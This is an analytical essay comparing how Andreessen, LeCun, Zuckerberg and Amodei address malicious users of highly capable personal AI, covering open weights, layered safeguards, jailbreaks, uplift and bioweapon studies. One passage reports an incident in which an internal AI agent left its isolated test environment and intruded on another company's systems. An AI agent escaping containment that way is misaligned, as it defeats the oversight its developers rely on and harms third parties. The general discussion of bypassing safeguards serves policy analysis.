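# How Manifestos for Personal Superintelligence Deal With Malicious Users

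## The problem of the malicious user and the documents compared

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for an AI that surpasses human ability and works for one person, on that person's own goals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants everyone to have one. He set out the idea in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), and at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). Other technology leaders have described something similar. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), foresaw an endlessly patient AI assistant, coach and adviser for every person. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called a superintelligent genius in everyone's pocket "an amazing advance" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but also wrote at length about what could go wrong with it.

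An assistant that helps people reach their goals also helps people whose goals are harmful, unless something stops it. Most users want help with things like studying or taxes, but a few want to break into a bank or poison a crowd, and skill at planning, programming and chemistry is as useful to them as to anyone else. The assistant can cause harm this way without malfunctioning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that "aligned" AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people give it, still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They add that many current alignment methods plausibly increase that risk, although they think the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle.

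Zuckerberg wants aligned agents, which he defines as ones that "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". On its own, this definition would commit Meta to helping a user who wants to poison someone, but he also mentions "important legal and safety boundaries". Public safety depends much more on how firm those boundaries are, and who can remove them, than on the definition.

### Who counts as a malicious user

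A malicious user is a person or small group who deliberately uses an AI to harm others. The category ranges from a lone thief who wants a more convincing fraud email to an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It doesn't include AI that does harm nobody asked for, or governments and companies that use AI to seize or keep power.

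Amodei separates these dangers with a thought experiment about "powerful AI", his term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run in millions of copies. He imagines it as a country of geniuses that suddenly appears somewhere in the world. The country might have hostile intentions of its own. It might instead obey whoever hires it, so terrorists could hire a few of its citizens. Or a dictator might own all of it. Researchers who classify AI risks draw similar lines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on malicious use and on malfunctions, which include loss of control, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats misuse separately from misalignment.

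Separating these dangers matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another, or make it worse. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can deny access to a would-be poisoner, but it also keeps power over everyone else who depends on the model. If it publishes the model, it gives up some of that power but can no longer deny anyone access.

People arguing in public often respond to concerns about malicious users by pointing to a different danger, the concentration of power. In a March 2024 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the case for locking AI away on security grounds by saying that the concentration of power through proprietary systems is "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He may be right that it is the bigger danger, but this doesn't address what happens after a terrorist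 downloads the model. Zuckerberg similarly objects that limits on what individuals can do with AI lead to centralization, although he also argues about defense directly.

Cautious writers can overlook the malicious user too. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) warns that AI can help both "good guys" and "bad guys", but the bad guys in that passage are mainly autocratic governments. Amodei's remedy is a coalition of democracies that gets ahead in AI and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips. That would do little about an attacker who lives in a democracy and pays for a subscription.

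Zuckerberg's passage on misuse cites a security incident in which an AI did harm unasked. He notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after the incident, which took place in the summer of 2026. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), the intruder was an internal OpenAI agent that should have been inside an isolated test environment. Such patching should also help against human intruders.

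### Hosted models, open weights and safeguards

A developer's options for dealing with a malicious user depend first on where the model runs. A trained model consists largely of weights, numbers set during training that help determine how it responds to a request. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers and its weights stay there, so the developer can filter requests and answers, close the user's account or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes these numbers, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model.

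Publishing a model is hard to undo. An op-ed from The Wall Street Journal, which Andreessen's firm republished on its website, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that once a model is out, "you have no real recourse to pull it back anymore". The op-ed replies that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups, which challenges the motives for regulation but doesn't answer Hassabis's point.

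Andreessen, LeCun and Zuckerberg mostly say "open source" where "open weights" would be more exact, since open source strictly implies more than the weights. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, report that people who download Muse Glimmer, a model Meta announced the same day as Zuckerberg's essay, will not have everything that went into making it. Fortune (2025) noted a similar complaint about Meta's earlier Llama models. The difference hardly matters for a malicious user, because the weights are enough to run the model and change it.

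Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, and hosted models have several layers of them. Suppose someone asks for help growing a dangerous virus. Developers train the model to decline. If the user gets around that training, which is called a jailbreak, a classifier (a separate system that checks the output) can block the answer. If the classifier also fails, staff who monitor accounts may notice the pattern over the following weeks.

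None of these layers is reliable by itself. Amodei concedes that all models can be jailbroken, which he says is why Anthropic added classifiers. In some models, these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting this kind of layering. It also reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

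A user who downloads a model's weights can leave out all of these layers except the refusals that come from training, and can try to train those away. Hosting makes monitoring possible but does not guarantee it. Zuckerberg promises a "fully private mode" in which not even Meta can see a person's information. Staff who cannot read the conversations will have a harder time noticing a pattern of misuse.

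### Uplift and the offense-defense balance

Uplift is how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person could use. Suppose someone with a search engine and a library has a 1% chance of making a toxin, and an AI raises this to 3%. The AI has tripled the chance of success, but 97% of attempts still fail. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much damage one success does.

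Estimates of uplift also go out of date. In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that current systems made it no easier to devise bioweapons, because they repeated information anyone could get from Google. Two years later Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements, as of mid-2025, suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. They were discussing different generations of models, and LeCun said that future systems were "a different story".

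Uplift describes only the attacker's side. The effect on everyone else also depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or absorbing the attack. This balance varies by field. Amodei thinks it is unfavourable to defenders in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccination, but he is more hopeful about computer security.

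Most of the case for giving everyone a highly capable AI depends on an assumption about this balance, which can be called symmetric defense. It holds that if attackers and defenders have the same AI, defenders do at least as well as before. Zuckerberg illustrates it with a cybersecurity superintelligence. One person who had it alone could break into almost any system. If everyone has it, he argues, people will use it to harden their systems, and all of them will become more secure than they are today. The first claim is easy to accept. The argument depends on the second, and its comparison with today needs support. A world in which everyone has such an AI could be safer than one in which a single person has it, and still be more dangerous than the present one.

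This assumption often comes with a separate claim that defenders will have better AI than attackers, or more of it. LeCun wanted progress so fast that "the bad guys always trail behind". Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. If they are right, this advantage could protect people even where symmetric defense fails. But it is hard to reconcile with the promise of access for all, because the larger the lead defenders need, the less equal access can be.

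### The documents and the questions

The comparison covers six statements by four people. Five are written texts, and the sixth is a claim LeCun made in interviews. He put it as "my good AI against your bad AI" in a conversation that *TIME* condensed and edited, so its exact wording is less reliable than an essay's. Andreessen's essay is nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world*), and Amodei's second is 20,000 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

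| Date | Statement | Author and position at the time | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2023 | *Why AI Will Save the World* | Marc Andreessen, co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz | Nearly 7,000 words | Essay |
| January 26, 2024 | "My good AI against your bad AI" | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta | A few sentences | Interview claim, to TIME |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | About 14,000 to 15,000 words | Essay |
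| July 30, 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | About 600 words | Memo |
| January 26, 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | About 20,000 words | Essay |
| August 10, 2026 | *The Future is for Everyone* | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | About 6,500 words | Essay |

Only Meta's two texts contain the phrase "personal superintelligence", and the others concern different levels of AI. Andreessen's examples in 2023 were two free chatbots, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. LeCun told *TIME* that the field still had to reach the intelligence of a cat. Amodei and Zuckerberg are writing about machines that outperform human experts, so a reassurance that was sound for a 2023 chatbot may not apply to those machines.

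All four men had money or a career at stake. Andreessen says at the end of the essay on a16z, his firm's website, that the firm backs AI companies, and Fortune (2023) noted that he was an early Facebook investor and a member of its board. LeCun worked for Meta when its policy was to release the weights of its most powerful language models. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found that the proposals in the 2026 essay "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Amodei's company sells access to hosted models, so it competes with free downloadable ones and could gain from rules that burden them more heavily. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, and they conflict over open release.

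Four questions bring out where the authors differ:

1. Does the author mention malicious users, or only runaway AI and concentrated power?
2. Who are the defenders, and what advantage do they have?
3. What restriction does the author accept?
4. What is the author's position on open release?

Not every manifesto discusses malicious users. Zuckerberg's 2025 memo has two sentences on safety risks and none on people who would do harm. Among authors who do address the problem, some rely on symmetric defense, while others expect defenders to hold a lead. It also matters whether the defenders are police and armies or everyone who owns a computer.

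The third question concerns restrictions, which can act at different stages. A law against making bioweapons applies whatever tools the maker used, but the police may learn of the crime only after people have died. Screening synthetic DNA orders can stop someone who already has the instructions. A filter on the model acts earlier, when the person is still asking how to begin. An author can favour one of these and reject another, so support for "restrictions" in general reveals little about which ones the author favours.

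An author's position on open release affects how much protection a filter offers. Someone who is refused a request on a hosted model can look for a downloadable model of similar ability, and Bengio's 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, a refusal that nobody bypasses would delay misuse by some months.

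## Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023)

Andreessen wrote the essay to calm people down. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). Andreessen addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four, often with scorn. He calls the fifth "the one I actually agree with" and says AI will without question make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

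Having said that, he can't dismiss the danger as imaginary, and he has to explain what anyone should do about it. He does so in about a tenth of the essay. He argues that AI is a tool, and any tool can serve good or bad ends. Some people would ban it for that reason, but he says a ban can't work because the knowledge has already spread, and enforcing one would take a tyranny worse than the crimes. He sees two remedies left. The authorities can enforce existing laws, which already forbid nearly everything harmful that a person might do with AI, and ban any new harmful use that turns up. The people who protect the public can also use AI. He concludes that the world will be much safer than it is today if the effort now going into banning AI goes into defense instead.

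### "Math and code"

Andreessen argues that AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to come by. It is only "math and code", he writes on a16z's website, and anyone can learn to build it from thousands of free courses, books, papers and videos. He expects it to be everywhere, like air. He argues that stopping its spread would destroy the society this was meant to protect, because a world government would have to monitor every computer and send thugs in black helicopters to seize rogue GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

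His argument for this step is convincing as a case against abolishing AI, because nobody can make the world forget how neural networks work. But knowing how to build AI is different from having a particular model. A free course can teach someone to train a small model, but it won't supply the chips, electricity and staff needed for a leading one. In June 2023 the strongest models ran on their developers' servers, and a terrorist could not have downloaded GPT-4, however much they had read about AI. Even in his own example, the helicopters are sent to find hardware, so AI has more in common with plutonium than "math and code" suggests.

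Controlling that hardware might not take a tyranny either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal that several critics had called Orwellian. Under the plan, China and the United States would both know where all the AI chips are, so neither would have to trust the other. The post, which isn't a reply to Andreessen, points out that the plan starts with ordinary steps like making chip factories register. It also repeats a story, whose source the blogger admits he can't find, about a Washington insider who kept hearing from tech people that only a world dictatorship could enforce some rule, and kept having to tell them that eggs or milk had been regulated that way for fifty years. Few factories make advanced chips, so registering them is much easier than watching every laptop, but it would do nothing about models that people have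 already downloaded.

Andreessen has a stronger case on those models. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, argues that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can turn to open models that have no constraints. This argument leaves out unsophisticated users, who may need the help most, and it covers only misuse that the open models of the time can assist. According to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 interview, Andreessen put open-weight models six months behind proprietary ones. If that is right, the best AI at any given moment is not yet as widely available as air.

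### Limits short of a ban

Andreessen's passage on misuse considers only two cases, AI banned everywhere and AI available everywhere, and a total ban is easy to argue against. A government could instead require tests before release, or stop a developer from publishing the weights of one especially dangerous model. A company could train its model to refuse help with pathogens. None of these measures would require the black helicopters that Andreessen associates with a ban. *Beyond the binary*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, sketches a position of this kind. It favors openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, together with public bodies that can monitor and respond to misuse. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, fervently agrees that AI will help bad people, but he adds that every technology lends itself to some uses more than others, and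 that "we need case-by-case thinking".

Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen makes arguments that bear on narrower limits, one of which comes from the fights over moderating social media. He grants that any platform that generates content will have some restrictions, and notes that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he says a slippery slope is "an inevitability", because once a framework for restricting terrible content exists, agencies and activists will demand more and more censorship.

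This is a reasonable worry for political speech, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. It is weaker for instructions on growing a pathogen, which hardly anyone wants to be freely available. The argument also applies to the bans Andreessen wants governments to place on each new harmful use of AI as it appears, since activists could try to stretch those too. Jacobs replies with the Latin maxim that abuse of a thing doesn't rule out its proper use, and says that otherwise we could have no laws at all.

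His other argument is that established companies exploit safety rules to shut out competitors. He cites Prohibition in the United States, when sincere "Baptists" campaigned for the law and "bootleggers" got rich from it, and adds that the biggest banks grew larger after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010. This is a good reason to look closely at who drafts an AI law. But the law may still be worth having, since a rule that favours large companies can also prevent deaths, and legislators can exempt small firms from the costly parts.

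### "That's a crime"

Andreessen gives four examples of misuse that are already crimes: hacking into the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act. He says existing laws cover "most" of the bad things people will do with AI, then goes further, saying he knows of no proposed bad use that is legal.

When the essay appeared in June 2023, American law had at least one gap. Publishing AI-made sexual images of an adult without that person's consent was not a federal crime until Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. That fits Andreessen's proposal to ban new misuses as they appear, but the ban took about two years, and a slow response would matter more if the harm were worse.

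Andreessen is mostly right about what is legal, but a law can forbid something without preventing it. The threat of prison deters people who expect to be caught and who fear the punishment. Someone who plans to die in the attack doesn't fear prison. A hacker in a country that won't extradite doesn't expect to be caught, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home may not either, because no company has a record of the questions. Japan's law against murder did not prevent Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, for which Japan executed the cult's leader in 2018, 23 years after his followers released the gas.

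Criminal law can stop crimes as well as deter them, and Andreessen puts prevention ahead of prosecution. Police can arrest people who are still preparing an attack if they find out in time. They often find out because an accomplice talks or a supplier gets suspicious. An AI that replaces an expert accomplice removes one person who might have talked, but if the model is hosted, its developer could notice the plot and report it. The enforcement Andreessen proposes would therefore probably work better if the most dangerous capabilities stayed on hosted models, which he never considers.

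Governments try to prevent the deadliest crimes as well as punish them. American law forbids bioweapons and also requires laboratories to register before they may keep anthrax. Andreessen seems to accept this kind of control for plutonium. His remedy suits fraud better than mass poisoning, because a fraudster usually does limited damage each time and has to repeat the crime, which gives the police several chances to catch him.

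### Good guys with the same AI

Andreessen acknowledges that prevention might seem to require a ban. He answers that the same capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of bad guys make it powerful in the hands of good guys, meaning the people "whose job it is to prevent bad things from happening". LeCun soon made a similar claim. Andreessen assumes that AI will help defenders as much as attackers, and the only reason he gives is that it helps both.

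Andreessen works out only one example, a response to fake people and fake videos. He proposes systems in which people verify themselves and their content with cryptographic signatures. A newspaper, for instance, would use a secret key to sign each video it publishes. Anyone could then use the matching public key to check that the video came from the newspaper and that nobody has altered it.

This would help with only part of the problem. A signature can show that a video is genuine, but a video without one might be a fake or might come from a witness whose phone doesn't sign anything, so the system becomes useful only once most cameras and publishers have adopted it. It would do little for a grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice from an unknown number. The example also doesn't illustrate the claim it is meant to support, because cryptographic signatures don't need AI.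 It shows that a defense can come from an unrelated technology, which is encouraging for fakes but gives little reason to expect the same for pathogens.

The rest of Andreessen's argument lists areas where he wants to put AI to work, "in cyberdefense, in biological defense, in hunting terrorists", without describing how it would help in any of them or what attackers would be doing in the meantime. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin later proposed speeding up specifically the technologies that favour defenders, but Andreessen's argument offers no way to identify them.

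Andreessen relies on professionals to protect the public from malicious users. He doesn't mention that this defense requires the professionals to have the best AI, but not the public. A government could give its cybersecurity agency a powerful model and keep it from everyone else. His reasons for wanting everyone to have AI are mainly education and competition, and defense against malicious users, as he describes it, isn't one of them.

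Andreessen also concludes that AI will make the world much safer than it is today, provided that "all of the effort and brainpower" now focused on banning AI moves to defense. He doesn't estimate how much effort that is or how much the defense would need. In 2023, few people were campaigning for a ban, and most of them were not virologists or network engineers.

Jacobs asks who will do the defensive work. Cyberdefense and biological defense sound to him like jobs for nation-states, but Andreessen argues against government interference throughout the essay. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes government when it funds people like him and objects only when it regulates.

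### The plan

Andreessen closes with five proposals, and the fourth gives part of an answer:

1. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not protect them from competition.
2. Startups should be equally free to build, without government help and without facing government-protected rivals.
3. Open source AI should spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".
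4. Governments should work with the private sector, "vigorously", in each area of risk to strengthen society's defenses, and should also use AI against problems like disease, malnutrition and climate change.
5. The private sector, scientists and governments should together drive American and Western AI to global dominance, including inside China.

So governments would handle defense, with companies as partners. A state can consistently spend on defense without regulating AI. But the fourth proposal includes no budget and assigns no duties, while the third allows no exceptions. If the defenses were late or inadequate, the plan would give a government no way to delay the release of a dangerous open model until they were ready.

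The third proposal also fits badly with the fifth. Andreessen lists hostile governments among the bad people whom AI will help, and he calls Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk. But a model that spreads without barriers will also reach China. He might say that American models running in Beijing are a form of American dominance, and his firm later made a similar argument.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

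Andreessen continued to defend the essay in public. Three weeks after it appeared, he debated the writer Sam Harris. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists "dangerous information" and regulation among their topics. That same month, a16z released a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and re-released it in January 2026, so the firm presumably still stands by the argument. By June 2026, Andreessen was advising the President as a member of a council on science and technology, according to CSIS's notice for an interview with him, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

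Andreessen has recently said little about misuse in his own words. In May 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam posted that AI safety has to work at the level of the whole ecosystem, "not (just) at the individual model level", because open-weight models exist, people can jailbreak them and malicious actors will take advantage. Andreessen (2026) reposted this with the comment "Co-sign." Naam's argument matches the containment argument of 2023, except that his "(just)" leaves room for safeguards on individual models. Andreessen's brief comment is weak evidence that he now favours them. In the August 2025 interview, as TBPN Digest reports it, the problem he acknowledged with open weights was that developers don't disclose their training data, and he expected them to solve it by releasing more.

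Andreessen's firm set out its policy in much more detail in April 2026, in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). Ramaswamy and Perault expect bad actors to misuse open tools, "as they inevitably will", and want enforcers to go after those people instead of blaming the tools. Andreessen took the same position in 2023. They add a discussion of limits short of a ban, and reject most of those that would bind open developers.

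They call some of these limits "bans in disguise". One example would be a law requiring developers to revoke a licence, since open source licences are by definition irrevocable. They also object to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to protect their models against certain kinds of misuse and to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. Developers who have published a model's weights can do little of either. They quote Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

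The comparison understates the developer's responsibility, because paper doesn't help anyone work out what to write, whereas a capable model might help a poisoner with the chemistry. A developer that can't control a model after publishing it also has reason to take more care over whether to publish, but Ramaswamy and Perault treat the loss of control mainly as a reason to ask less of the developer.

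They would still place disclosure duties on the companies that carry out pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and they expect the company that sells an AI product to be responsible for most of the harm it does. That may work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but when a malicious user downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, there is no seller. The developer isn't liable either, so the only person left to hold responsible is the user, who was willing to commit the crime.

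Their best argument is about marginal risk, the risk that openness adds beyond what hosted models already present. They cite a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded that the government should monitor open models without restricting them. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the agency's 2024 report was based on much weaker models, and its advice to keep monitoring suggests it expected that its conclusion could change.

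They also have a stronger version of the containment argument than Andreessen had in 2023. Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, by the firm's own count, and Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. No American law can recall those copies, and an American limit on open release would leave Chinese developers free to publish. This weakens the case for the United States acting alone, but not the case for an agreement that includes China.

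Other companies have admitted the danger more readily. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it was published, but Anthropic did not (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

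In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that no bill can let anyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides, and also deal with catastrophic risks. He tells people who want no restrictions at all on open models to "pick at most one". Andreessen attempts both in his third and fourth proposals, which succeed only if the defenses are good enough to make restrictions unnecessary.

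## LeCun's claim that good AI will beat bad AI (2023 to 2026)

Andreessen gave almost no reason to expect defenders to win when attackers have the same AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, offered one. He thinks openness speeds up the whole field, and that criminals can't keep up with a field that moves fast.

LeCun made this claim to TIME in January 2024. The interviewer, Perrigo, had asked what made him sure that open release wouldn't be very dangerous if attacking with AI turned out to be easier than defending with it. Perrigo wrote in his newsletter that he wanted to test LeCun on this point because, though agnostic about extinction, he thought AIs could be dangerous long before they were superintelligent.

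LeCun replied that many of the things people said about this were "basically complete fantasy". He said society could either keep future systems secret and hope the bad guys didn't get them, or open them as widely as possible so that the good guys stayed ahead. He preferred openness, which he said would set "my good AI against your bad AI".

LeCun never said whether attacking would be easier than defending. If it is, faster progress for everyone could make things worse, because attackers would gain more from each improvement than defenders would.

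His slogan rests on several claims, not all of which he made in that interview. He thinks current models add little to what a malicious person can already find. He also thinks well-meaning people are more numerous and more capable than malicious ones, so open release helps the well-meaning more. And he expects better AIs to take down bad ones.

### The RAND study

LeCun supported his claim that current models add little by citing a new report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play malicious groups planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult that wants a global catastrophe. Three teams worked on each scenario. All three had the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed language models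 from summer 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which makes sense for an attack that fails if either half fails. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give.

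The teams with a language model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the internet-only teams' 3.52, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to guide a real attack.

LeCun summed this up by saying the models don't make it easier to come up with a bioweapon recipe. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because 12 teams are too few to detect a modest effect. The published figures imply a 95% margin of error of about one point, so the true effect could have been anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thought RAND had overstated its result, since the teams only had to write a plan.

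The study is also imperfect evidence for open release. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Its safeguards were part of the reason it was of little use, and people can try to remove safeguards once they have a model's weights. However, users could more easily persuade the other model to answer, and the teams using it did no better, which supports LeCun.

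Mouton and colleagues added two teams with hardly any knowledge of biology or language models, whose plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. No similar team worked without a model, so the results don't show whether the AI helped these amateurs. A third extra team, skilled at getting around safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24, under a less strict scoring procedure. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature.

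LeCun's better argument is that an attack is hard to carry out even with a good plan. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that even with precise instructions for building a rocket engine, a team of 50 experienced engineers would still blow up a dozen before one worked. He thinks the same is true of bioweapons. The historical record supports this. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

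We can't infer much about later models from these results. Mouton and colleagues warned that they hadn't measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and they advised people to keep watching. A year later, in another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users.

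The report LeCun cited illustrates the asymmetry he had been asked about. According to its introduction, a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine against such a virus can cost over $1 billion. If these figures are roughly right, defenders in biology need far more than equal access to a model.

LeCun conceded to TIME that future systems would be different, then immediately described what they would do for science, medicine and business. He did not name a level of ability at which he would stop releasing weights. When asked whether Meta's approach would stay appropriate as its models neared human-level intelligence, he said "the first-order answer is yes".

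### Whether attackers would trail behind

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can download them on the same day. An extortion gang and the hospital it plans to attack then have access to the same model, so the hospital has an advantage only if it has more computing power, better staff or an earlier start.

LeCun's argument relies mostly on the people using AI. In 2026 he asked whether the good guys were "faster, smarter, better, more numerous than the bad guys", and answered that they certainly were. They surely are more numerous, but numbers help only where people's efforts add up, as when thousands of programmers look for flaws in software they all use. A million well-meaning people who use their AI for tax returns do nothing to protect a hospital, which may have three IT staff and many old machines.

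LeCun also expects AI advances to spread quickly, which would make it hard for anyone to keep a lead. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that any breakthrough would be "widely disseminated really quickly", and that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, within three months. When Fridman suggested that nobody would ever be way ahead, LeCun said this was the history of the world, "a cat and mouse game", meaning that each advance meets a countermeasure. That seems more realistic than a world where the bad guys always trail behind, but it's less comforting because attackers are sometimes ahead.

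Developers could give defenders a lead by releasing a new model to them first and to everyone else later. Anthropic took the first step in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. LeCun disputed how dangerous the model was, writing on X, as quoted by NewsX, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". Still, such a head start is the most direct way to keep the bad guys behind, and it requires someone to withhold the model from the public for a while.

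### Police, armies and guns

The TIME interviewer also asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI. LeCun repeated his slogan and added that smarter, good AIs would take the bad one down, "the same way we have police or armies". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open source AI.

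LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, and that many people have "insanely powerful weapons" even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

LeCun is right that a monopoly on force doesn't require the police to own every weapon. They have the legal right to use force, and more people, training and equipment than any criminal. Perhaps a government with much more computing power than its citizens could keep order in a similar way, even if everyone had the same model.

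But guns are an odd example to reassure people with. More than 40,000 people in the United States died from gunshots in 2023, over half of them by suicide, and the police, who usually arrive after the shooting has started, prevented few of those deaths. To the extent that this is tolerable, it is because one person with a gun can kill only so many people before someone stops them. Governments are much stricter about weapons that can kill thousands at once, such as anthrax. If future AI could help with mass killing, the comparison would be a reason to keep that ability away from the public.

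The police can also get a warrant, search a house and arrest the owner, which AI can't do on its own. A smarter AI elsewhere can't detect or disable a downloaded model running on a computer in someone's basement with no internet connection. To find and disable such machines, it would need to monitor a great many private computers, which is the sort of surveillance that Andreessen feared a ban would bring.

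LeCun's most detailed example avoids these problems. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined Vladimir Putin sending an AI to persuade every American to vote a certain way. LeCun said it would never reach them because it would have to talk to their AI assistants first, which would be at least as smart and would throw its messages away like spam.

Personal assistants could work well against fraud and propaganda because the attack has to pass through an assistant the victim controls. Each person who gets an assistant is protected whether or not others have one. Assistants wouldn't help against a virus, which can infect people without passing through their assistants, or against a break-in at the company that keeps the victim's medical records.

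### Guardrails built into the system

LeCun relies on good AIs to catch bad ones, but he also wants to build AI that can't help anyone cause harm. He thinks large language models are the wrong way to do this, because people can always jailbreak them. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he proposed to "hard-wire" objectives into a system so that its design prevents it from producing output that breaks its guardrails. He thought choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

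The design needs a world model, which predicts what would happen if the system took an action. Given a task, the system searches for a series of actions that would complete it without breaking a guardrail. One guardrail LeCun has suggested is that the system shouldn't obey a person if that would hurt other people. If a user asks for a plan to poison a reservoir, the system predicts that people will die and rejects the plan, however cleverly the user words the request. By contrast, a language model has only learned from examples which requests to decline.

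LeCun said in 2026 that such guardrails "cannot be jailbroken", assuming that the world model is accurate. That accuracy is hard to achieve with a malicious user, who can hide the purpose of a request. If someone asks only how to grow a bacterium, the system would have to predict what that person will do with it. Someone who downloads the whole system could presumably delete the guardrail, so the design suits a hosted model better than the open release LeCun favours.

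LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines over decades. TIME added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. Unlike jet engines, guardrails also have to withstand malicious users who constantly look for weaknesses.

### Bengio's reply

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and calls him a friend, answered the good-AI argument in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He doesn't attribute the argument to LeCun, and he describes it as the claim that if everyone had their own AI of human level or above, the good AIs would win because there are more good people.

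He first objects that a well-meaning owner may not have a well-behaved AI, since nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system does what its owner intends. This risk of malfunction also affects defense, because a hospital can't rely on an AI guard it can't control.

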